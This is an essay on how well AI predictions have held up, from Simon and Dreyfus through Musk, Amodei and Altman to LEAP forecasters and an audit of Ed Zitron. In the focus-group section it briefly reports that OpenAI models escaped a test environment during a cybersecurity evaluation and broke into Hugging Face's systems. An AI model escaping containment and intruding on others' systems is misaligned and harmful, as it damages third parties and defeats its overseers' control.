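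Whether Dreyfus was right depends on how literally a reader takes him. He often wrote that something was impossible for "a digital computer", although other passages show that he meant a computer using the methods of the 1960s, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He was right about those methods, which never produced general intelligence, but wrong if his claims are read as covering all digital computers. Critics could also cite a chess game against him. Simon told Stewart that Dreyfus had written about a ten-year-old beating an early chess program, and that a program at MIT beat Dreyfus shortly afterwards.

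Dreyfus was mostly right, but Muehlhauser found that AI researchers rarely answered his arguments and often misrepresented them when they did. Nearly thirty years after Dreyfus's report, Simon was still accusing him of starting the "myth" that AI had a disappointing record.

### Why funders cut the money

The dates alone cast doubt on the usual account, in which failed predictions led to the funding cuts. When the American government stopped paying for machine translation in 1966, none of the deadlines in the table had passed. By the time of the British cuts in 1973, only the deadlines for the four 1957 predictions had passed.

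The American cut followed a report by ALPAC, a scientific panel that the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had sponsored to assess progress in machine translation. The panel found that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". The government then cancelled its funding for all translation projects. The sponsors had not received the working translation system they had paid for. Translation researchers may well have oversold their work, but predictions about chess or human-level machines had little to do with the cut.

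Missed predictions played a clearer role in Britain. The Science Research Council, which paid for most university research there, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. His report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), divided the field into three parts. He thought advanced automation and computer models of the nervous system had both made respectable, if disappointing, progress. He mainly criticized the work meant to connect them, such as building general-purpose robots.

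Lighthill's central technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". Simon's chess example shows the problem: with about 20 possible moves each turn, a program faces 400 positions after one move by each side and 8,000 after the next move. Adding computer power barely helps. Lighthill argued that programs succeeded only when people built in a lot of detailed knowledge about one narrow problem, so success with one problem told you little about general intelligence. Chess programs were still at the level of a good English club player, even though computer manufacturers had put considerable resources into them. (This is awkward for Simon, who blamed the slow progress in chess on a lack of effort.)

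Lighthill also wrote that researchers' embarrassment had grown with "the lamentable failure of such inflated predictions". In 1972, respected scientists were still writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check such claims against the record of earlier ones. But he added that the robot work's own aims were enough to judge it a failure, so he would probably have reached the same verdict even if Simon had never put a date on his predictions.

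The council may not have needed much persuading. It was worried about costs and indicated quite strongly to Lighthill what it expected him to find, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). Haigh goes further, saying the report was meant to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh. Agar (2020) argues in *What is science for?* that Lighthill himself had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. McCarthy pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field, and Lighthill said he had spent two months on it.

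Lighthill also predicted that AI would break up over the next 25 years as its useful parts joined engineering, psychology and biology. He was right that specialised systems would do best for a while and that general ones would not arrive in the twentieth century, but the field did not break up. American researchers founded a national AI association in 1979, and the British government restored the funding in the 1980s.

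In the United States, the big change of 1973 came from Congress, which barred the defence research agency ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. Legislators acted because many people thought during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over university research. The ban affected basic research in general, and it hurt the leading AI laboratories because ARPA had been giving them large sums without competitive review or specific deliverables. Haigh thinks it is unclear whether Lighthill's report had any effect on American funders.

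Haigh also doubts that there was a winter in the 1970s. The AI special interest group of the main American computing association grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership reflects interest rather than grant money, and the elite laboratories may have had a few bad years while the wider field grew. But Nils Nilsson, a historian and AI researcher whom Muehlhauser cites, says that the promise of applications kept overall funding up, and he calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

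Inflated expectations are a much better explanation for the downturn of the late 1980s than for the earlier funding cuts. Companies had rushed to build expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988 before the bubble burst. Researchers had seen it coming, and introduced the term "AI winter" in a 1984 panel discussion to warn each other about overselling. But people had mostly oversold commercial software, and Muehlhauser found little sign that the boom was based on predictions of when human-level AI would arrive.

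Scarce funding may have been a cause of some of the bad predictions as well as a result of them. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982 that when AI funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

### Who paid

The founders who made the boldest predictions had very successful careers. Simon and Newell shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1975, eight years after their deadline passed. Simon won the Nobel Prize in Economics in 1978, and Minsky also won a Turing Award. Awards mostly reward old research, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone still trusted these men's forecasts. Invitations to speak are slightly better evidence, and at the main international AI conference in 1977, Simon, Minsky, McCarthy and Simon's academic descendants gave six of the nine invited papers.

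Michie's laboratory did not escape the cuts, although Michie published the fairly cautious survey of 1972. It seems to have suffered partly because of other people's predictions, but the council also seems to have had its own reasons for wanting to cut funding.

The failed predictions also led people to mostly stop giving dates for human-level AI. One large collection of forecasts contains only three that individuals made between 1971 and 1992. Older researchers had learned not to overclaim and warned younger colleagues against it. This caution probably protected the field's credibility, but it left the public with very few expert estimates for two decades.

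### What a database of 95 predictions can show

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI. They reduced each timeline to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

The predictions often differed by 50 years or more. The most common range was 16 to 25 years away, which included 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones. They found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die.

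Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, and they agreed with her. Several people, including Good, were on both sides of the comparison, and Darrach, the Life journalist, was among the experts.

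Armstrong found that 54% of researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence gave a date 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, 47% of futurists and 13% of everyone else. The samples are small, though, and these differences do not show that any group is more accurate.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a separate problem with the comparison with failed predictions, which is that predictions with short timelines fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed. The three 10-year predictions are half of the failures but a third of the total. If the failures look just like the whole set, the newer predictions must follow a different pattern from the old ones, which is nearly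 the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

Repeatedly predicting that AI is 20 years away isn't necessarily a bad sign either. If AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year until it does, the median wait is 20 years in 1960 and still 20 years in 2000. A forecaster who believed this could give the same answer for decades without contradiction, though it would mean they had learned very little in that time.

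The founders were unusually optimistic. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version with 65 predictions, in which all six from before 1980 predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of that happening by chance is 1.6%. The median answer in the 1972 survey was about 50 years, so people who volunteered a date in public were much more optimistic than survey respondents. Later surveys also tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements do.

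AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concludes that individual forecasts must often be wrong by decades, because they disagree so much, but that a large group of them may still be fairly informative. A typical prediction made in 2010 was for 16 to 25 years ahead, between 2026 and 2035, and those dates are only now starting to arrive.

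## Company leaders who set dates and missed them

The heads of AI companies usually predict dates much closer than 16 to 25 years away, so people can check their predictions fairly soon. They also sell the technology they make predictions about, and the same date can be a forecast, a target for their engineers and an advertisement. Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI have all made short-term predictions that critics now list as failures. Some of these predictions came true late, some were false, and a few are too vague to grade with much confidence.

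### Musk on self-driving cars

Since 2013 Musk has set dates for self-driving Teslas more than twenty times and missed nearly all of them. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure."

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could stop it, and sent out the first cars without an employee in January 2026. That was 61 months after the end-of-2020 deadline, a lateness ratio of about 4, the same as for Simon and Newell's chess prediction. The fleet was also far short of the predicted million. On December 4, 2026, Tesla had 1,958 vehicles on the driverless register in Texas, where most of its service areas are. Even if it had as many elsewhere, the total would be less than 0.5% of a million.

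Musk has come closer with shorter deadlines. In January 2025 he said the Austin service would start in June without anyone supervising the cars. It started on time, but with supervisors. The first cars to run without them were 7 months late. Going by *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026), the whole Austin fleet was about 14 months late. Musk also said a new Tesla would drive itself from the factory to its buyer's home by the end of June 2025, and one did.

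In April 2025 Musk was "confident" that by the end of the year Tesla owners could sleep while their cars drove them around many American cities. Customers' cars still need a driver who watches the road, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*. Dow adds that Tesla's standard answer on timing was "end of next year" for a decade, and that in October 2026 it became "middle of next year".

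One of Musk's claims was false rather than late. He said in 2016 that every new Tesla had the hardware it needed for full self-driving. Tesla has since acknowledged that even cars with a later computer, Hardware 3, cannot drive unsupervised. Those cars need a new computer, and *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that some owners who paid for full self-driving do not know whether they will get a free upgrade.

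Driverless taxis themselves were a reasonable thing to predict. Tesla's robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles by early December 2026, and those of its rival Waymo over 200 million, according to Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. (Tesla did not say whether its figure includes supervised miles.)

### Musk on AI smarter than any human

In March 2024 Musk posted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", according to the Inquirer article *Elon Musk* (2024). A month later he said "my guess" was "probably around the end of next year". The headline of Morris (2024), *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, leaves out "guess" and "probably". Musk also named things that could hold AI back, including shortages of chips and electrical transformers, according to PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass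 Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*.

This prediction was more careful than most of his predictions about cars, but he did not say what "smarter" meant. If it means better than any person at one difficult thing, Deep Blue met that standard at chess in 1997. If it means better than every person at every intellectual task, the prediction had not come true by the end of 2025 and still has not, since radiologists beat the best chatbot on difficult scans in the 2026 test. There are many possible tests in between, such as knowing more about all academic subjects combined than any one person does, and AI may well have passed some of them on time.

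### Amodei on code

On March 10, 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure.

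Journalists made his prediction sound firmer. Fortune (2025) wrote that AI "will be writing 90% of all the code produced", and Entrepreneur wrote that it would write "every line of code within the next year". Both articles also quote his own sentence, which includes the word "may".

Whether the prediction was right depends mainly on whose code he meant. He was wrong in September 2025 if he meant all the code in the world. If he meant code at Anthropic and similar companies, it is less clear whether he was right by then, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The prediction was also about adoption, although people often treat it as one about capability. A system that could write 90% of a bank's code might write only 30% because the bank does not trust it with the rest.

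In the same interview, Amodei made a bigger prediction and gave it a probability, which makes it easier to score. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two, three or perhaps four years, AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work. He said people might laugh at him for ten years if it did not happen. At 75%, the midpoint of his range, his Brier score will be 0.06 if the prediction comes true by March 2029 and 0.56 if it does not.

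Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That may be a fair description of the general trend, but someone whose forecasts can be off by a year or two should not give deadlines of three to six months, as he did for the 90% figure.

### Altman on agents

AI agents carry out tasks with several steps instead of only answering questions. On January 6, 2025, Altman wrote in his blog post "Reflections" that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and have a material effect on what companies produce. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI CEO* (2025) used the similarly cautious "could", but NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) reported that he had predicted agents "will" join the workforce.

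Strictly speaking, a statement that something "may" happen cannot fail. If we read "may" as "probably will", Altman made one very weak claim and one strong one. The weak claim, that the first agents would join the workforce, required only one company to give real work to one agent, and this had happened by the end of 2025. The strong claim was that agents would change the output of companies, but there was little sign by then that they had done so at most companies.

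Newport argues in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that Altman's prediction failed. He reads it alongside a bolder one from Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, who said 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started doing things in the real world, such as filling in paperwork and booking hotels. Considering them together is a reasonable way to judge what OpenAI led people to expect, but it makes Altman's prediction seem stronger than it was.

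| Claim | Deadline | At the deadline | Late 2026 | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2019: Tesla has driverless taxis | End of 2020 | False | True | 61 |
| Musk, 2019: it has over a million of them | End of 2020 | False | False | At least 71 |
| Musk, January 2025: Tesla's Austin taxis have no supervisors | June 2025 | False | True | 7 for the first cars, about 14 for all |
| Musk, April 2025: Tesla owners can sleep on the way | End of 2025 | False | False | At least 11 |
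| Musk, 2024: AI beats everyone at every intellectual task | End of 2025 | False | False | At least 11 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of all code | September 2025 | False | Unclear | Unclear |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of the code at leading AI companies | September 2025 | Unclear | Close, if not true | Unclear |
| Altman: some agents do real work for companies | End of 2025 | True | True | 0 |
| Altman: agents materially change most companies' output | End of 2025 | Probably false | Unclear | Unclear |

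These leaders were more accurate when they predicted that a technology would exist than when they predicted how much of it there would be. A prediction that driverless taxis will exist comes true with only a few of them, but a million would require factories, permits and customers.

### What happened to their money and access

Critics often cite the missed dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the predictions about superhuman AI, code and agents as missed and does not make the distinctions in the table.

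Musk's missed dates do not seem to have put off Tesla's customers. Subscriptions to the company's supervised self-driving software rose by 67% in a year to 1.74 million, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a report on Tesla's results for the third quarter of 2026. Customers can judge the software by driving with it, so they can think it worth buying without believing Musk's next date.

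Tesla's profit fell by 43%, but this is poor evidence that the missed dates cost it money. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) links the fall in operating income to higher spending on AI and on Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. The Chinese report also mentions lower car prices and less income from selling regulatory credits.

Some investors sued Tesla in 2023 over the missed dates, arguing that Musk had misled them about self-driving. A judge dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that Musk's statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. So Musk's reputation for optimism may have protected him in court.

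Anthropic also did well after Amodei's deadline. In December 2025, *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) described it as a $183 billion startup whose models many companies preferred to OpenAI's. Anthropic did lose access to the US government when the Department of War designated it a "supply chain risk" and ordered it off the department's systems. But Amodei described a failed negotiation and a three-day ultimatum in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, and there is no sign that his prediction about code contributed to the decision.

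### Why a missed date may cost an executive so little

Investors have good reason to worry more that a promised technology will never work than that it will arrive late. Suppose that self-driving will add $100 billion to a company's value on the day it works, and that investors want a 10% return for each year they wait. If they expect it in one year, it is worth about $91 billion to them today. If the date slips by another year, it is still worth about $83 billion, but if they learn that it will never work, they lose the whole $91 billion. An executive who misses a date and immediately gives a new one is telling investors that they face only the smaller loss.

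Delays add up, and on the same numbers a ten-year wait would reduce the value to $39 billion. But a company can raise a lot of money in the meantime, and shareholders who sell early may never bear the cost.

This effect is hard to see in actual share prices. Tesla's shares fell by more than 3% at one point in after-hours trading on October 21, 2026, the day it gave the new date for customers' cars. The company had also just reported a lower profit than analysts expected, so nobody can tell how much the new date contributed to the drop, if at all.

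Executives can also move a deadline before it arrives. In March 2024, Musk gave 2025 as his date for AI smarter than any human and 2029 for AI smarter than all humans combined. In September 2025, more than three months before the first deadline, he said it could happen by 2026 and moved the second date to 2030. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025) called this "one of his starkest forecasts yet", though both dates were a year later than before. It is reasonable to change a forecast when the evidence changes, but a speaker who doesn't mention the old date makes a delay look like a new prediction.

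Executives also benefit because few people check their predictions. The AI Forecast Ledger had graded only five predictions by September 2026, and these were chosen for being the "loudest", so we can infer little about forecasters in general from their success rate of one in five. Even people with money at stake can find it hard to get an answer. When Tesla took questions from shareholders in October 2026, one about upgrades for Hardware 3 ranked fifth, with the support of 652,900 shares. Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked questions, and none of the analysts on the call asked about it, according to Lambert.

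But lack of checking cannot explain Musk's case, because journalists and hobbyists have tracked his self-driving dates for years. For the listener in the earlier Bayes example, two independent failures at 90% confidence would cut trust from 50% to about 1%. Musk's failures are not independent, since they all depend on the same technology, but a listener should still have stopped taking his dates literally long ago, and many probably have. They may treat "next year" as a sign that Tesla is still working hard on the problem, so another miss does not surprise them.

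These three men are also a skewed sample, since they are famous partly because their companies survived. An executive whose company ran out of money after missing a date would be a much better example of a reputational cost, but hardly anyone would remember the prediction. So these cases show that an executive can miss dates and prosper, but not how often that happens.

### Whether the public trusts them

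Americans do distrust people who work on AI. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) analyzed Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys of a nationally representative panel of US adults. In February 2024, 1,555 people rated AI scientists and scientists in general, as did 1,716 people in February 2025. Another 1,538 people had rated climate scientists in November 2023. They rated each group from 1 to 5 on 13 items, and AI scientists received the worst ratings overall.

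The researchers put this down mainly to prudence, and in particular to a belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. That was the item with the lowest score in both years. But the biggest gap between AI scientists and scientists in general in 2025 was on trustworthiness:

| Item (higher is better) | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 0.26 |
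| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 0.59 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 0.52 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 0.52 |
| Avoid cutting corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 0.11 |

People seem to doubt AI scientists' honesty more than their knowledge. If missed dates had made the public think that AI experts don't know what they are talking about, we would expect a large gap in perceived competence, and that gap is fairly small. But people could also see a missed date from someone with a product to sell as a sign of dishonesty.

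The last survey took place a month before Amodei made his prediction about code, and before the deadline of every prediction in the earlier table except the two from 2019, so the failure of the later predictions cannot explain the ratings. Ratings did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025. The questions were about AI scientists, not company heads, and did not mention predictions.

Low ratings may not reduce public funding much either. In 2025, people's views of AI scientists, together with their own politics, explained 20% of the variation in their support for federal funding of AI research, compared with 46% for science in general.

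Focus groups from the summer of 2026 come closer to testing whether people listen to executives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious, a message-testing firm, gives no sample size and names no sponsor. The script argued for AI safety rules, so the sponsor probably wanted to know how to promote those rules.

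The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident from that July, which LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

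The tests do not show that conservatives had stopped believing these executives because of their failed predictions. Engagious does not report asking anyone about past predictions, and conservatives might distrust the three men for their politics, or because people who warn about a product while selling it sound insincere. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, and openly admitting that the risks sound like science fiction. Either change could have made the rest of the message more persuasive.

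The incident may also have worked better because it was concrete. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for reasons that have little to do with who gives them: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. If this is right, a warning from a scientist with a perfect record might have done just as badly in July.

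Engagious also tested an optimistic script with these groups, and participants did not believe many of its claims about how AI would improve health, food production and the economy. To test whether missed dates are part of the reason, researchers could give two randomly chosen groups the same warning from the same executive and tell only one group about the dates the executive had missed.

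## Sceptics and forecasters who expected too little

An executive who expects too much of AI looks wrong when a deadline passes, but someone who expects too little looks wrong only when AI does something earlier than they predicted. In 2025 and 2026, that happened to most people who had made numerical forecasts. A few were well-known sceptics, but many more were AI researchers, economists and skilled forecasters with no obvious reason to play AI down.

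### A mathematics forecast that was 28 years too late

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences answered a survey about AI's future. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

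The researchers expected a wait of about 29 years, but it took 21 months, a lateness ratio of 0.06. A median of 2054 does leave some room for an early solution, because a researcher who thought the chance was the same every year would have given about a 4% probability to a solution in the first 21 months.

Sarma and colleagues point out that the answers to such surveys also depend quite strongly on how the questions are framed. In 2025 another group of experts gave a median chance of 60% that by 2040 AI either solves a Millennium problem or only "substantially assists" in solving one.

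Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025. Traders in a small prediction market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, put a 55% chance on a solution between 2025 and 2029, while six of the seven problems were still open. But 17 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a median date of December 2035 in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). That question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Publication can take years, so their date may be less wrong than it looks.

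### What the LEAP panel expected

The best record of recent expert forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of over 300 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy, 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters (people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments about world politics). Panel members answer new questions every month.

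| Question | LEAP forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to master it by the end of 2030 | AI scored 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
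| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in skilled human hours | Medians of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $105 billion by August 2026 |

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the forecasts, and a reader commented below it that the test had only 15 problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 33% by solving five. The four best models before it had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. The median forecast of 14% meant about two problems, so a lucky model could have exceeded that forecast.

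The forecasts of task length are harder to excuse, because the panel made them so late. This "time horizon", measured by the testing group METR, stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of December, over seven months later, which is only 18 minutes longer than the Mythos result.

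Panelists have raised their long-term expectations slightly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. The experts' average rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The second survey came before the results in mathematics, so the next update may be larger.

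Experts in the LEAP survey predicted on average that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the world had followed a "rapid" scenario, in which AI does years of research in days. The Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario, but changed the wording after readers objected that a vote share is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think she is 90% likely to win.

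### An older tournament, and technologies that disappointed

Forecasters underestimated AI in a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. Four questions were about how well AI would do on tests. On average, superforecasters gave the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and AI experts gave them 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

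The superforecasters' worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which they had thought 2.3% likely. Their forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, slightly worse than the 0.90 for Simon's chess prediction.

In the same tournament, these forecasters expected too much of green technology, so it would be unfair to call them pessimists about technology in general. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 (it cost $7.50), and that machines would remove 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Over all 38 settled questions, superforecasters did about as well as the experts. A superforecaster's bad record on AI tests is a reason to distrust their next forecast about AI tests, but a much weaker reason to distrust their forecast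 about a war.

### Forecasters who got the tests right and the money wrong

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey at the end of 2024 that produced much better forecasts. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through the site's newsletter or posts on X. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

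| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
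| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exactly right, and the median forecast was too high on one. So people who follow AI closely can predict test scores a year ahead fairly well. Forecasters who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, but the gap was small enough to be chance.

They did worse at predicting AI's real-world effects. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", and it did. Giving a 30% chance to one event that then happens is not much of a failure, but Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts had also underestimated how much AI could help non-experts with biology. They overestimated public worry about technology.

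The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI puts the correct one at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

### Why the forecasts were too low

In several of these cases, people seem to have assumed that a fast trend would slow down. Respondents whose forecasts for the hacking test were too low tended to write about how hard it was, without extrapolating from past scores. The companies were cautious too. Epoch AI found that OpenAI was reportedly planning to grow about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic at most four times, both below the trend. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) shows that the two together had already grown 3.5 times by August.

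Todd describes the same mistake in his own forecasts. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread test scores at first. Going from 2% to 4% may take about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he treated it like going from 10% to 12%.

In the 2022 tournament, a simple rule that extended the trend did at least as well as the individual forecasters. But that method isn't necessarily safe. Scores on the software-fixing test fell short of their forecast, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high.

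### Todd's ranking of the groups

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. In October 2026 Todd compared both sets of predictions with what had happened over the previous 18 months.

He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and that the general public had also been far behind. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were too optimistic, though only a little: someone who had read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. (AI 2027 was also too fast, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress at about 75% of its pace by July.)

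Todd's rule roughly fits one of the executives' claims. Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months at most, and about 20 months later this was close to true at the leading AI companies. The rule does not fit Musk's prediction of a million robotaxis.

There is reason for some caution about the ranking, partly because the result suits Todd, whom critics had accused of believing executives' hype when he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. He does list his own misses, including the 7% chance he gave to AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, which gets a Brier score of 0.86. A bigger worry is that the ranking covers a period when progress sped up, so people who always give the earliest dates will look best, whether or not they know anything. The same comparison in 1967 would have put Simon and Newell, who had also given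 early dates, near the bottom.

The ranking also depends on Todd's choice of measures, which were mostly test scores, mathematics and revenue. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. By late 2026 AI had not had a large effect on employment, so on jobs the groups that expected slower progress look more accurate so far.

### Dan Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

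Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter attacking the AI industry. The programmer and writer Dan Luu calls him the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checks Zitron's forecasts against events, working through one example at length and then giving a list.

In a talk in November 2024, Zitron said that Meta was "kind of a dying company", and that firms such as Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. In 2025, revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft. Profits at all three rose by 15% to 21%. Zitron had relied on an outside firm's estimates of Facebook's traffic, which Luu considers too inaccurate for the purpose.

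Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes two later entries from the list, which are easier to grade:

| Zitron's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, will sell cheaply, and even $10 billion is implausible | False: it sold for $60 billion in 2026 |
| The AI bubble will burst "no later than Q2 2026" | False on any ordinary meaning of "burst" |

After the forecast about the bubble, Luu found mostly claims that were unfalsifiable or about the future. He left out statements that were already wrong when Zitron made them, such as the January 2026 claim that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Luu says that in mid-2026 Zitron conceded a limited improvement.

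Luu says he has no strong view for or against AI progress. In 2022 he found that famous futurists were mostly wrong, but he has also argued since 2015 that people underestimate AI's ability to take over human jobs. He also discloses that he owns stakes in AI companies only through index funds and a few early investments, and that he once failed a telephone interview at an AI lab. His background doesn't change facts such as Meta's revenue, but it could have affected which claims he noticed. Luu chose Zitron because people cite him so often, so the audit is evidence about Zitron, not about sceptics in general.

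Luu mainly objects to Zitron's reasoning. He says a person could have the same record with sensible arguments that did not work out, but he thinks Zitron quotes figures that do not support the conclusion.

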